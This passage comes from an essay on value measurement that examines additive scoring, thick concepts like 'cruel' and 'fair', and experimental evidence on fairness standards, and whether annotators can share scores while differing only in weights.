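These results are weaker evidence against shared scores than a reversal like that of A and B. Average placements within a country usually followed the expected order, so the countries disagreed mainly about how far apart the cases were. Mexican respondents may also have misunderstood the answer "Extreme/Cannot do", and the vignettes concern health, not morality. But if people in different countries see the same headache or bad knee differently, a researcher can't assume that they see the same unfairness in the same way.

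### When the scores do not add up

The weighted sum also assumes that each dimension contributes to the verdict independently of the others. If this is false, an analyst can find a difference in scores where there is none. Suppose that Carol and Dan now agree that shares by hours score 3 for fairness and 2 for care, while shares by need score 1 for fairness and 3 for care. Carol adds the two scores. Dan multiplies them, because he thinks care is worth little in an unfair arrangement.

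| Division | Fairness | Care | Carol's verdict (sum) | Dan's verdict (product) | Dan's care score if he were adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by hours | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Shares by need | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

An analyst who knows the fairness scores and believes that both judges add fairness and care will subtract the fairness score from each verdict to recover the care score. This gives the right answer for Carol. For Dan it gives 3 and 2, as if he thought shares by hours were the more caring division. The analyst concludes that Carol and Dan rank the divisions' care in opposite orders, although they agree on every score. If the analyst can also adjust Dan's weights, 12/7 for fairness and 3/7 for care reproduce his verdicts exactly, and the mistake about how he combines scores shows up as a difference in weights. Asking Dan directly how caring each division is would expose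 the error.

The same assumption appears in the philosophical debate over killing and letting die. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead for the sake of an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath, and the other finds him already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that this conclusion assumes a factor makes the same separate contribution wherever it occurs. If factors can interact, the difference may not matter in this case but still matter a great deal in others.

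Jonathan Dancy goes further with the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another. Dietrich and List quote his example of illegality, which is usually a reason not to do something but can be a reason to do it when someone is protesting against a law that interferes in private life. They call a theory atomistic if adding the same property to two sets of properties never changes which set outweighs the other, and holistic if it sometimes does. A weighted sum is one kind of atomistic theory. Dancy's example is holistic, because keeping the law normally outweighs breaking it, but not once we add that the law interferes in private life.

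None of this makes a score depend on the observer. Everyone might agree that the protester's act is illegal and that its illegality counts in its favour. Conversely, A and B might both add up their scores faithfully and still disagree about how fair each division is. For Dietrich and List, an option has or lacks a property in a given context regardless of who is judging, unless someone includes the judge in the context.

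A researcher can easily mistake a difference in context for a difference between observers, though. Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest does not take the biggest piece of cake. Taking the medium piece is polite when a bigger one is on the plate and greedy when it is the biggest left. Two annotators who saw different plates would give the same piece different scores for politeness, and would swap scores if they swapped plates. A researcher has to show all the annotators the same alternatives to rule this out.

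Ordinary moral judgments do not always follow the additive form either. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, 786 respondents judged stories in which the agent, the deed and the consequences could each be good or bad. In a high-stakes story about an airplane, good consequences improved the judgment less when the deed was also good, but only if the agent was bad. In a low-stakes story about syphilis, this happened only if the agent was good. The rating scale may explain part of this, since a rating near the top has little room to rise.

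Schwarz defends additivity as a rule for describing values. Happiness seems to break this rule, because a virtuous person's happiness makes things better while a vicious person's may make them worse. Schwarz replies that what matters here is whether people get what they deserve, and that we should revise our list of ultimate values until their contributions add up. This is reasonable advice for someone working out her own values, but in a test of shared scores, a researcher who adds desert to the list only after seeing the ratings gets another try at fitting the model to them.

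## Whether words like "fair" and "cruel" can be split into description and evaluation

"Cruel", "fair" and "loyal" express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, while "wrong" and "good" express thin concepts, which evaluate with little description. If Ann tells a friend that what her brother did was cruel, the friend learns that somebody suffered and that Ann condemns it. If she says only that it was wrong, the friend can't tell whether he lied, stole or forgot a birthday. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he considered such concepts "action-guiding", because they typically indicate a reason for acting, and "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on how things are.

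Most value dimensions are thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once, and it is hard to see how they could be otherwise. A thin dimension such as goodness would only repeat the verdict on the action, and a purely descriptive one such as hours worked would not be a value. A few entries on Schwartz's list, such as power and stimulation, come close to pure description, but fairness, care, loyalty and honesty do not.

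In the weighted sum, the annotator scores the descriptive part of a word like "fair" or "cruel", and each person supplies the evaluative part as a weight. This works only if the two parts can be separated, which Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising also requires.

### Description plus approval

Separabilists hold that they do come apart. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, gives the simplest analysis of this kind, for the word "tactful":

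x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good in virtue of being T.

On one analysis, to call a remark tactful is to say that it is T and that it is good because it is T, where T is a set of features that people can identify without evaluating anything. R. M. Hare held a view of this sort. He added that once I have judged something good for being T, consistency commits me to judging everything else that is T good as well, so T covers exactly the things I would call tactful. Given a list of the features in T, an annotator could score tact and leave the approval to whoever sets the weights.

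Simon Blackburn had a moral reason for wanting to separate description from evaluation. He observed that people who call grown women "cute" are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration, desire or envy. If we could not separate the appearance from the admiration, he argued, we could not criticize anyone for admiring it. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a reply for inseparabilists, who deny that the two can be separated. They can accept that "cute" implies something about an infantile appearance and still object that no such appearance makes it appropriate to admire a grown woman.

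### McDowell's outsider

The best-known argument against splitting goes back to John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. Suppose the virtue is chastity and the outsider cannot see, even in imagination, why anyone would admire it. The argument runs:

1. If a thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation, the description alone fixes what the concept applies to.
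2. An outsider who had grasped the description could then apply the word to new cases just as insiders do, without grasping its evaluative point.
3. No outsider could do this, because the cases have nothing in common at the descriptive level.
4. So the concept does not split.

Philosophers call this the disentangling argument. Roberts thinks that later writers, including Williams and Hilary Putnam, constructed it from remarks McDowell had made for a different purpose. McDowell was writing about evaluative concepts in general, including thin ones, and wanted to show that they need not correspond to any value-free way of sorting things.

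Many separabilists reject the opening step, because a concept can have two parts without the descriptive part fixing what it applies to. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka propose that "x is distributively just" means that x is good and has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning does not specify those features. An outsider who understands the descriptive part therefore knows only that the word applies to distributions. To tell which distributions it applies to, he must know which features make a distribution good, or at least which features the insiders believe make it good.

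Blackburn makes a similar point with an invented group of "fattists", who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not sneer at Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. "Fat" is a plain description and the sneer is a separate attitude, yet the attitude partly determines whom the word applies to when said with a sneer. Roberts concludes that the disentangling argument defeats only analyses like Hare's, on which T and the thick word apply to exactly the same things.

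That seems right, but it only defends the separabilist's view. The annotator still needs a description that determines the score. From Elstein and Hurka's analysis, she can conclude only that a split of $50 each between Adam and Bill is the sort of thing that can be just, which she already knew. To score the split, she must decide whether hours, equality or need makes a distribution good, which is an evaluation. Once somebody has made that decision, she can use their account to write a manual, because any distribution with the chosen features would be just. Roberts reads Blackburn's account as leaving less room for such a manual. If a finite list could cover all the reasons for exempting people like Pavarotti, we could add the list to the description, and the outsider would be able to use the word after all.

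Elstein and Hurka's account of courage creates a further difficulty for the weighted sum. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm. Suppose a man runs into a burning temple to save a relic, and two annotators rate the danger to him at 5. A believer rates the relic's worth at 8 and an unbeliever rates it at 2. The believer should then call the rescue courageous and the unbeliever should not, even though they agree about the fire, the man's motives and the meaning of the word. They disagree about how much relics matter, which looks like a difference in weight, but it changes how they score the act for courage. They would agree again if the man's own estimate of the relic decided the matter, but then they would also have to call it courageous to risk death for something trivial, such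 as a bottle cap, if the agent treasured it.

### Whether outsiders learn such words

Hare accepted that the description fixes what a word like "chaste" applies to, and he thought outsiders could learn to apply it. An outsider can notice how new cases resemble old ones and use this to predict what insiders will call chaste. He can then use the word in inverted commas, to describe without evaluating. Blackburn seems to do something similar with "cute", since he describes what the word's users respond to without sharing their response.

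However, describing the general type of case is much easier than predicting every new one. Williams thought that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a word like "chaste", whereas Hare's outsider doesn't need to. Both sides rely on intuitions about what an outsider could do, but an experiment could test these. Researchers could show people fifty acts that a community has sorted into chaste and unchaste, without explaining why the community cares, and see how well they sort the next fifty. A high score would count against McDowell only if the participants had not worked out what the community admires and started to imagine admiring it too.

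### What cruel acts have in common

McDowell expects outsiders to fail because evaluative concepts may be shapeless. A concept is shapeless if the things it applies to share no feature that we could identify without evaluating. Margaret Little gives examples for cruelty, which Väyrynen reports in *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, a supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a person when sending out party invitations, but the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. Little thinks we cannot say what the cruel cases share and the spinal tap lacks without using the concept of cruelty. Roberts makes the same point about tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to interrupt rudely before someone makes a blunder.

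Shapelessness is compatible with the common view that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way (the supervenience of the evaluative on the non-evaluative). Supervenience requires some such difference between any cruel act and any act that is not cruel, but the difference can vary from one pair of acts to another.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised an objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), a paper mainly about thin moral concepts. We learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They argue that if the examples had no descriptive pattern, learners would have nothing to pick up, and it would be a mystery how children come to use the word as adults do.

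On Roberts's account of shapelessness, cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, but this feature is evaluative, and a person who lacks the concept cannot pick it out. A shapeless concept therefore need not be a random list. This does less to explain how a child learns the concept, since the child has only faces, voices and injuries to go on, and those are ordinary facts. Perhaps those facts form a pattern that is too complicated for anyone to state. In that case, a team still could not write a rule for cruelty, but an outsider might learn to recognize it from enough examples. Roberts grants that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

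Väyrynen doubts that evaluation explains why we can't describe cruelty independently of the concept. We may also be unable to say what all pains have in common, across every creature that feels them, without using the concept of pain, yet hardly anyone concludes that "pain" is an evaluative word. The lack of an independent description of cruelty may therefore reflect a general limit on our ability to define words.

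### Whether calling an act cruel means calling it bad

Väyrynen himself argues in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the evaluation is pragmatic. Speakers normally convey it when they use a thick word, but what they say can be true without it. His clearest evidence comes from words that some people find objectionable. People who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they are equally reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is. If the praise were only part of what it means to call her chaste, they should have no trouble with the denial or the question, since neither involves calling her chaste. Brent Kyle, who places the evaluation in the word's meaning, replies that objectors think nobody can be chaste, and that asking whether Isolde is chaste treats it as possible.

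If Väyrynen is right, an annotator can truthfully score an act as cruel without condemning it. The main evidence against this view is that some denials sound contradictory, such as saying that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but in no way bad for being cruel.

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested such oddness on 779 English speakers. Each participant read sentences in which a speaker conveys something and then takes it back, and rated whether she contradicts herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). In some sentences she takes back only a hint, in others part of a word's meaning, and in others the evaluation in one of twelve thick words. The average ratings for each type of sentence are below, with an example of each.

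| What the speaker says | What she says she does not mean | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The chocolate is good value | That we should buy it | 2.70 |
| Zoe ate some of the cookies | That she left some | 3.04 |
| Amy's behaviour was friendly | Something positive about it | 5.98 |
| Amy's behaviour was rude | Something negative about it | 7.29 |
| This is a couch | That it is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |

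The ratings for thick words were much nearer to those for the couch than to 3, the approximate rating expected if the evaluation were only a hint. "Cruel" averaged 8.05 when it described behaviour, almost the same as the couch sentence (8.07), while "honest" averaged 5.12, near the middle of the scale. Sentences about a person's character gave similar results, with 6.22 for positive words and 7.21 for negative ones.

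*Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020) reports three attempts to explain the gap between positive and negative words, which had already appeared in a smaller experiment with 205 people. In one, 399 people rated the positive words as more intense, so the gap does not come from negative words being stronger. The gap also remained when people were asked how natural it sounds to call an act "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad", a task meant to discourage them from thinking up exceptions. But 190 others agreed more strongly for negative words than for positive ones (6.9 against 5.8) that a speaker who does not mean the evaluation should not have used the word. The high rating for "cruel" may therefore partly express disapproval of people who insult others and then take it back.

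*The polarity effect of evaluative language* (2022) later found the same gap for "good" and "bad", so a mixture of description and evaluation can't be what causes it. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) showed that people can use positive words in a weakened sense for acts that only meet expectations, as when we call a cashier honest for giving the right change. They found no such use for negative words. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) compared thick words in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive words that are equally pleasant or unpleasant, using the cancellation task, word associations and a task in which people fill in a missing word. Thick words behaved differently from the matched descriptive ones, which strengthens the case that they form a class of their own. But there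 was no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words, so the gap looks less secure than it did in 2021.

None of this refutes Väyrynen. The twelve words did not include "fair" or "loyal", and Willemsen and Reuter deliberately left out words about religion and sexual morality, from which he takes his clearest examples. The test also works best against one pragmatic view, that the evaluation is a conversational hint. If using a thick word instead presupposes the evaluation, the evaluation could be hard to take back even though it isn't part of what makes the sentence true. Bianca Cepollaro, commenting on the experiments in a symposium, observes that each side can treat the result it likes as basic and explain the rest by some secondary mechanism.

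The ratings are also compatible with both separabilism and inseparabilism. "Bachelor" can be split into "unmarried" and "man", even though nobody can call Tom a bachelor and then deny that he is unmarried without contradiction. An evaluation can likewise belong to the meaning of "cruel" and still be a distinct part of it.

In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Willemsen describes an experiment with Judith Martens in which a speaker calls what Jim did cruel but adds that she is not saying he should have acted differently. For every thick word they tested, the contradiction ratings were below the midpoint of the scale and lower even than those for hints. People apparently hear a criticism in "cruel" without hearing a final judgment about what Jim ought to have done. A score in the weighted sum should work the same way, since an act's cruelty counts against it but other considerations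 may still outweigh it.

### Putnam's entanglement

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam argued that a thick concept such as cruelty both describes and evaluates, and that we cannot factor it into a factual part and a value part. He called this the entanglement of fact and value. For example, a historian can help explain a rebellion by writing that a king's cruelties provoked it, and a parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticizing him. Williams thought that thick concepts refute at least "the simplest oppositions of fact and value".

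How far words like "cruel" undermine the distinction between description and evaluation depends on how strong that distinction is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, evaluations express attitudes or commands and cannot state facts. This version is hard to maintain if "the king was cruel" is both an evaluation and a true statement about the king. The weak version only sorts terms into evaluative ones and all the rest. It leaves open whether evaluations can state facts, so "cruel" can count as evaluative without causing any difficulty. Putnam objected to a strict dichotomy but had no objection to drawing a distinction where it is useful.

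Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" can survive even if description and evaluation are entangled. To close it, a thick claim would have to be evaluative in meaning and also follow from a pure description. In 1958, Philippa Foot thought she had found such a claim. She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. A reply modelled on Hare's uses the same form of argument for "lewd". If an overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and lewd things are bad in a way, then anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display must condemn it, which is absurd. Foot could answer that refusing to use a word does not stop it from applying, just as a dried plum is still a prune to someone who hates the word "prune".

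Inseparabilists cannot easily side with Foot, however. On Roberts's account of shapelessness, the features that make one act tactful can recur in another without making it tactful, so there is no useful rule for getting from pure description to a thick word. That leaves a gap between the ordinary facts and the score. Dupré's point about reasons for action puts the gap in the same place.

### A manual for scoring cruelty

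Suppose a team has to write instructions for annotators who will mark acts as cruel or not. Little's examples make a convenient trial set.

| Act | Causes physical pain | Intended to hurt | Benefits the one who suffers | Cruel, according to Little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog | Yes | Often | No | Yes |
| Teasing a sensitive person | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Forgetting to invite someone to a party | No | No | No | Yes |
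| Performing a spinal tap | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Neither physical pain nor intention sorts the four acts correctly. The rule "an act is cruel if it makes someone suffer and does not benefit the sufferer" does, and an annotator could apply it without any view about cruelty. But a referee who sends off a player and a woman who breaks off an engagement also make someone suffer without benefiting that person, and few people would call either cruel. If the team kept the rule despite such errors, its annotators would agree with one another quite well, but they would be scoring suffering without benefit to the sufferer rather than cruelty.

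The natural fix is to add "without a good enough reason". The referee and the woman now pass, but the new clause is evaluative. Two annotators might score parents who leave a baby to cry itself to sleep. They agree that the baby will be distressed for an hour on each of three nights, and that the parents will sleep better for months. Only one of them thinks the better sleep is a good enough reason, so they give different scores. As with the relic in the burning temple, the score depends on how much the annotator thinks something matters.

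Inseparability is a problem for the third premise of the separation assumption, that an annotator can read a score without drawing on his own values. If no value-free rule captures cruelty, he has to use some evaluative outlook to apply the word, but it need not be his own. If Williams's anthropologist can enter a community's outlook in imagination, an annotator may be able to judge what the parents' neighbours would consider a good enough reason, even if he thinks the neighbours are wrong. The premise fails outright only if imagination is not enough and he must share their values. It is also doubtful if the instructions don't specify whose outlook to adopt, because he will then probably use his own.

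The second premise, that the facts of an action fix its score, is in less danger. Someone can hold that the facts about the baby and the three nights settle whether the parents' conduct was cruel, and that only people who have the concept can tell. McDowell thinks that people who share an evaluative outlook can detect real features of a situation that others miss. Williams also allowed for knowledge here, since he thought that some people are better than others at seeing that an act would be cowardly, and that hearing it from them can be "a genuine discovery". Supervenience alone would not establish the premise, because two annotators could each always give the same score to the same facts and still disagree with each other.

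Williams's kind of knowledge is also local. Allan Gibbard invented the word "gopa" to stand for another society's term of praise that has no English equivalent. On Williams's view, members of that society may know that an act is gopa, while an English speaker who has not learned to think as they do can neither assert nor deny it. Different societies may even understand courage differently enough to have distinct concepts of it. The first premise, that a dimension's name means the same to everyone, would then be false, and two annotators could each read a score correctly but write different numbers under the same heading.

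## Fairness and its competing standards

Two annotators don't have to come from different societies to write different numbers under the same heading. Carol and Dan could be neighbours and still apply different standards to the envelope money. A simple way to score a division against a standard is to count the dollars that would have to change hands before the division met it, so that 0 is perfectly fair and higher numbers are less fair. If Bill's need calls for $60, the scores are:

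| Division (Adam / Bill) | Scored by equal shares | Scored by hours | Scored by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: $50 / $50 | 0 | 22.73 | 10 |
| Shares by hours: $72.73 / $27.27 | 22.73 | 0 | 32.73 |
| Shares by need: $40 / $60 | 10 | 32.73 | 0 |

If fairness is scored by hours, the split by hours is the fairest and the split by need is the least fair. Scoring by need reverses their positions, whatever the exact figure for need, as long as it gives Bill more than half. A difference in weights could not produce this reversal, just as it could not produce the conflicting rankings of Judges A and B.

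With three standards and one sum of money, adding up each row always gives the lowest total to the standard in the middle, so it isn't a neutral way to choose between them. Here the equal split has the lowest total, 32.73, compared with 42.73 for the split by need and 55.46 for the split by hours, only because $50 lies between $40 and $72.73.

### One concept, several conceptions

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with different conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, while disagreeing about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Similarly, Carol and Dan can agree that it is unfair to pay two men differently for no good reason, even though Carol thinks five extra hours are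 a good reason and Dan does not.

Ronald Dworkin explained the distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) with the example of a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. If his daughter convinces him that something he does himself is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He gave his children the concept of fairness and left them to work out what it requires. Annotators told to "mark how fair this is" are in the children's position, and each has to supply a conception of fairness.

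In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie argued that the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts. They can rank the parts differently, and each side knows that others contest its ranking. Gallie also required the sides to trace their use back to a shared exemplar, since otherwise they might be talking about different things.

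Fairness easily meets most of these conditions. It has no obvious founding exemplar, but it does have undisputed cases, which can partly serve the same purpose. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, a review of experiments by economists, note that when money is "manna from heaven" and nobody has earned it, all the fairness views they discuss imply an equal split. Carol and Dan would also agree that giving Adam $90 is unfair to Bill.

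### Whether Carol and Dan are arguing about the same thing

Some disputes disappear once people separate two meanings of a word. William James told of campers who argued about whether a man who circles a tree "goes round" a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. James pointed out that the man does if "goes round" means passing north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back in turn.

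We can try the same with "fair" by replacing it with "matches the hours" and "matches equal shares". Carol and Dan now agree on every description, but they will probably still argue about what the employer should do. That alone doesn't show that they disagree about fairness, because people who agree about what is fair can still want different things.

Suppose Carol and Dan both want the equal split, Carol because Bill is poor and Dan because he considers it fair. Carol still thinks Adam has a legitimate complaint but that kindness to Bill outweighs it, while Dan thinks Adam has nothing to complain about. They still disagree, even though they agree about the facts and about what to do, and neither uses the word "fair". "Legitimate complaint" might also have two meanings, but the more words we have to treat this way, the less plausible it is that they disagree only about words.

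The first premise of the separation assumption was that "fair" means the same to everyone, so that Carol and Dan have the same standard in mind. If they share a concept of fairness but have different conceptions of it, the word means the same to both, yet they apply different standards. At most one of them can then be right about how fair the equal split is. If they mean different things by "fair", both can be right. They give the equal split different scores in either case.

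### Estimating standards and weights together

All this assumes that real people hold different standards. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues tested this in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007) with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, to invest in two games. A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. In each game, two players' earnings went into a common pot. Each player learned the other's investment and rate of return, then proposed a division. One proposal, chosen at random, determined the payment.

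The researchers considered three fairness ideals. Suppose Kari invests 200 kroner at the high rate and earns 800, while Ola invests 100 at the low rate and earns 200, so the pot holds 1,000.

- Strict egalitarians divide the pot equally, so Kari's fair share is 500.
- Liberal egalitarians divide it in proportion to the investments, because players choose what they invest but not their rate. Kari's fair share is about 667.
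- Libertarians let each player keep what his or her investment produced, so Kari's fair share is 800.

Players also want money for themselves. In the model, player i chooses the amount y to keep from a pot of X so as to maximize

V_i(y) = γ × y − β_i × (y − m_i)² ÷ (2X)

Here m_i is the share the player considers fair, β_i is the weight the player gives to fairness, and γ is the value of money. The best choice is y = m_i + γX ÷ β_i, unless this exceeds the pot. This is the fair share plus an extra amount that shrinks as the weight on fairness grows. As in the rival formula, both the fairness standard and its weight can differ from person to person.

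A single choice can't show both which fairness ideal a person holds and how much more than her fair share she is willing to take. If Kari keeps 700, she may be a strict egalitarian who takes 200 more than she thinks fair, or a liberal egalitarian who takes 33 more. But when both players invest the same amount at the same rate, every ideal gives each player half. In that game, Kari would keep 70 per cent of the pot if she were a strict egalitarian and about 53 per cent if she were a liberal egalitarian. This is why the researchers varied the investments and the rates.

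They estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. The students also differed in how much weight they gave to fairness. About 35 per cent cared so little about it that they usually offered nothing, and another 35 per cent acted mostly in line with their ideal. Leaving out any one of the ideals made the model fit clearly worse. A model with a single shared ideal is a special case of those reduced models, so it could not have fitted better than they did.

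The students asked for 73 per cent of the pot when the players' investments or rates differed and 71 per cent when they were identical, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that they did not pick whichever ideal paid them best, which would have justified keeping an average of 59.3 per cent in the first kind of game and 50 per cent in the second.

The share of strict egalitarians may be somewhat too high. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all their money, putting 200 kroner into one game and 100 into the other. A student who saw that a partner had invested only 100 could guess that the other 200 had gone into the second game, and might have seen no reason to pay the partner less. Working fewer hours is a more convincing sign of contributing less. The shares also depend on the assumption that everyone holds one of these three ideals, and the researchers could not tell which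 ideal any particular student held.

### Judges with nothing to gain

Spectators with no stake in a case show more clearly what people consider fair, because self-interest doesn't affect their choices. In an experiment that Almås and her colleagues review, one of two workers on an online platform earned $6 and the other earned nothing. Spectators from the general population of the United States and Norway could then move money between them. For some pairs, a lottery had decided who earned the $6, and for others, the more productive worker had earned it. In a third version, a lottery decided, and half of any money moved was lost.

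In the experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Americans and Norwegians both accepted more inequality when it reflected performance, but Americans accepted more in every version. Libertarians, who let even the lottery result stand, were more common in the United States. Egalitarians, who equalized pay even when one worker had produced more, were more common in Norway. The share of meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck, was similar. The researchers stress that the spectators had complete information and faced identical situations. The two nations differed significantly in their fairness standards but not in the weight they gave to efficiency, which is close to the reverse of the separation assumption.

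Results from Norwegian adolescents, also in the review by Almås and colleagues, follow the same pattern. Most fifth-graders were egalitarians and most students from seventh grade on were meritocrats, but the researchers found no change in selfishness between the ages of 10 and 18. Fifteen-year-olds from families with little income and education were more often egalitarian than their peers, but no more or less selfish. Apparently, people can differ in what they consider fair, or change their views of it, while giving fairness about the same weight against their own gain.

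*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Views differed between countries mainly on whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the Western world, while AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study, reports high acceptance of luck as a source of inequality in China and India.

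These experiments infer a standard from what people do with the money, which leaves other explanations open. A Norwegian who equalizes pay after a performance contest may think the winner deserved more but feel sorry for the loser, and that would be a difference in weights. The researchers also calculated the share of meritocrats by comparing groups that saw different versions, so they did not watch anyone apply a meritocratic standard across cases. People may also disagree about the facts of a lottery. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck. Someone who thinks fate or God chose the winner may hold the same view of fairness as a Norwegian who thinks nobody did.

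### The same file, read from two sides

When people do have a stake, their idea of a fair outcome can shift towards their own interest. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe several experiments on this in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants read the file of a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. Each was randomly assigned to play the motorcyclist or the driver. Before negotiating, they wrote down what settlement they considered fair and predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for an accurate prediction.

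On average, the motorcyclists judged a fair settlement to be about $17,700 higher than the drivers did, and they predicted an award about $14,500 higher. In a later version, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the file. Six per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of pairs who knew their roles from the start.

Since chance assigned the roles, the two groups presumably cared about fairness equally at the outset. The bonus gave them a reason to be honest, at least about the judge. Most likely, people who knew their side read the evidence in its favour. The third premise fails for them because they could not score a settlement without bringing in their own interests. But a team that wants fairness scores doesn't have to recruit annotators with a stake in the dispute.

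### What information does to spectators

Konow, whose study supplied the envelope question, thinks findings like these are evidence about stakeholders and leave open whether fairness itself is subjective. He takes the idea of the impartial spectator from Adam Smith. He reasons that if spectators share the same values, they disagree mainly because they guess differently about details a story leaves out, so relevant information should bring their answers together.

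Konow tested this on 1,383 students with eight stories, each with a shorter and a longer version. In the short version of the envelope story, respondents learned only that Adam had worked more hours than Bill. In the long version, they learned that he had worked 8 hours and Bill 3. Nobody saw both versions of a story. Four of the eight stories are below, with the standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) in brackets.

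| Question | Average with less information | Average with more information |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's part of the $100 | $60.2 (6.7) | $73.4 (6.1) |
| Damages for an injured motorcyclist, up to $100,000 | $55,157 (about 34,500) | $33,245 (about 20,200) |
| Cut in a mill's pollution that would cost jobs | 42.1% (24.9) | 60.1% (15.7) |
| Part of a hospital budget for preventive care | 44.8% (16.9) | 56.7% (8.9) |

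The variance in respondents' answers fell in all eight stories, and the fall was statistically significant in all but the envelope story. Answers to that story were already close together because many respondents with less information had guessed that Adam worked 60 per cent of the hours. In seven stories, the information also explained more of the variance than all the respondents' personal characteristics combined, including sex, race, field of study and income. In the envelope story, the information explained 52 per cent and personal characteristics explained 7 per cent. The exception was a story about a magazine publisher's merger, where personal characteristics explained 8 per cent and the information explained 5 per cent.

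The envelope result is stronger than the missing significance suggests. Giving Adam $50 was $23.40 below the average, so even a few such answers would have raised the variance considerably. With 112 respondents and a variance of 36.8, at most seven can have chosen the equal split. Nearly all these students rejected Dan's standard when the two men differed only in hours.

*The Moral High Ground* (Konow, 2008) reports a companion experiment in which relevant information reduced stakeholders' bias to insignificance and promoted a kind of consensus among both stakeholders and spectators.

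How far this supports shared scores depends on what counts as relevant information. Konow defined it as information that significantly changed the average answer, and he found suitable wording partly by trial and error. The result isn't circular, because he didn't select information for its effect on the variance, but his definition can exclude information that divides people. Suppose respondents learn that Adam is naturally quick with his hands. Half raise his pay by $10 because he got more done, and half lower it by $10 because the work was easier for him. The average stays the same but the answers spread out, so this information would not count as relevant. Konow reports that information which left the average unchanged usually had no significant effect on the variance either. This makes such divisions less likely in his stories, though he could test only the details he thought of.

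The envelope story leaves out an obvious consideration, the two men's needs, so it only sets hours worked against equality. People might still agree on $73 if they knew that Bill couldn't pay his rent, but the experiment didn't test this.

The sample limits what the comparison with personal characteristics can show. All the respondents were students at one American university, most of them presumably close in age and outlook, and a characteristic that hardly varies in a sample can't explain much of the variance. Norwegian or Chinese respondents could have agreed among themselves on a different answer. The experiment in the United States and Norway comes closer to testing this, since its spectators also had full information and no stake, and the two nations still differed.

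Konow also asked respondents for a verdict on how much Adam and Bill "should" receive. A student could answer $73 because paying by hours worked is fair, or because it gives people a reason to work. The fairness reading is natural in the envelope story, but most respondents may not have been thinking about fairness in the stories about the merger and the hospital budget.

Even if Konow is right, his view fits the separation assumption poorly. He supposes that informed spectators share their principles and also largely agree on how to trade them off. That would support shared scores but leave little for personal weights to explain. The remaining spread was also not always small, since informed respondents still typically differed from the average award by about $20,000.

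People with no stake in a dispute can still be biased. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, argues that being a spectator is necessary for complete natural impartiality but not sufficient, because a spectator may take a liking to one of the parties. He adds that even saints who cared only about following impartial principles might disagree about what impartiality requires.

### Splitting the dimension

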